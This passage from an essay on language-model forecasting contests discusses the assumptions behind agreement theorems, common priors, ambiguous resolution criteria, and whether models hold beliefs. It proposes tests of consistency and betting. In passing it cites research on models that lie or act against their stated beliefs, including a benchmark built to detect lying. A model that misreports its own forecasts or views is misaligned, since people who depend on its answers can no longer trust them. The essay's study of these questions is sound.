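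The theorem also assumes that both parties update correctly, and research on how models respond to irrelevant and conflicting evidence suggests that they often don't. Copies can agree after a discussion only because one deferred to the other. A better test is to give two copies separate evidence and check whether they reach the forecast that the combined evidence supports (61% in the example), not just whether they agree.

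For models from different developers, the assumption of a common prior is doubtful, since they learned from different data in different ways. *The Complexity of Agreement* defends the assumption by questioning whether you have grounds for favouring your own prior, when for all you know it was switched with someone else's at birth. For forecasting models, a track record is one such ground. If model A has beaten model B on a thousand earlier questions, both have a reason to trust A's prior more.

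Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, prove that people with the same prior can agree to disagree when they understand ambiguous language differently. If model A counts any two quarters of falling output as a recession and model B waits for an official announcement, they can exchange forecasts forever without converging. Precise resolution criteria remove this kind of disagreement before the contest begins.

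### Does a disagreement require beliefs?

Some people would say that two language models that give different answers don't disagree, just as two thermometers that show different temperatures don't, even though at least one of the thermometers is wrong. On this view, disagreement requires beliefs, and a model that produces "62%" because such numbers tend to follow such questions has no more of a belief than a thermometer does.

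On another view, stable and consistent dispositions are enough for a real disagreement. If A's forecasts and bets reliably imply a higher probability of recession than B's do, they disagree about the recession, whatever is going on inside them. Some philosophers go further and say that beliefs consist of such dispositions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes this position, interpretationism, according to which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its actions well enough. Interpretationists don't have to choose between the two views, because they think a model with sufficiently consistent dispositions has beliefs.

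The evidence on consistency is mixed. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested models on claims whose truth was uncertain and found that they lacked rational and coherent probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also cites work in which models took contradictory actions when a problem was framed differently, or acted against their stated beliefs. However, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, reports that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. Much of this work is on models from early 2025 or before, so an organiser should test the competing models.

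If a model's dispositions are enough for it to hold a position, the tests for a real disagreement are fairly simple. The gap between the models has to persist across repeated runs and rewordings of the question, and after the models exchange evidence. Each model's probabilities also have to be consistent, so that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to about 100%. Its bets should match its forecasts too. To check this, the organiser can offer the model contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens, at prices from 40 to 80 cents in random order, and find the highest price it accepts. A model that forecasts 62% should buy at 58 cents and refuse at 66 cents. If it still buys at 75 cents, its forecast and its betting imply different probabilities, and it isn't clear which one the other model disagrees with.

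If disagreement requires beliefs in a stronger sense, the organiser also needs evidence that the model's answers come from an internal picture of the world. *The MASK Benchmark* cites research of this kind, including a study in which a model trained on moves in the board game Othello maintained an internal representation of the board. But most organisers don't have the access needed to look inside commercial models, and such evidence wouldn't convince someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness.

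For scoring forecasts and settling bets, the second view seems sufficient. Scoring formulas use only the numbers and the outcome, so they work equally well for a model with beliefs, a model without them and a weather simulation. Beliefs matter more when people describe the results. "Claude thinks there will be a recession" is a stronger claim than "Claude forecasts a recession at 62%", and a contest can support only the second. Beliefs also matter for judging honesty, since a model can lie about its forecast only if it believes something else.

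The main weakness of the second view is that an assigned position can pass all of its tests. A model whose prompt tells it to be optimistic about the economy may forecast and bet optimistically in every run, however the question is worded. That disposition is real but belongs to the combination of model and prompt. An organiser can enter the combination in a contest, but shouldn't report its forecasts as the model's own view without first removing the instruction and asking again. If the developer trained the optimism into the model instead, there is no instruction to remove, and on the dispositional view the optimism is the model's own position. Someone who thinks disagreement requires beliefs would still want to know whether the model believes its optimistic forecasts.
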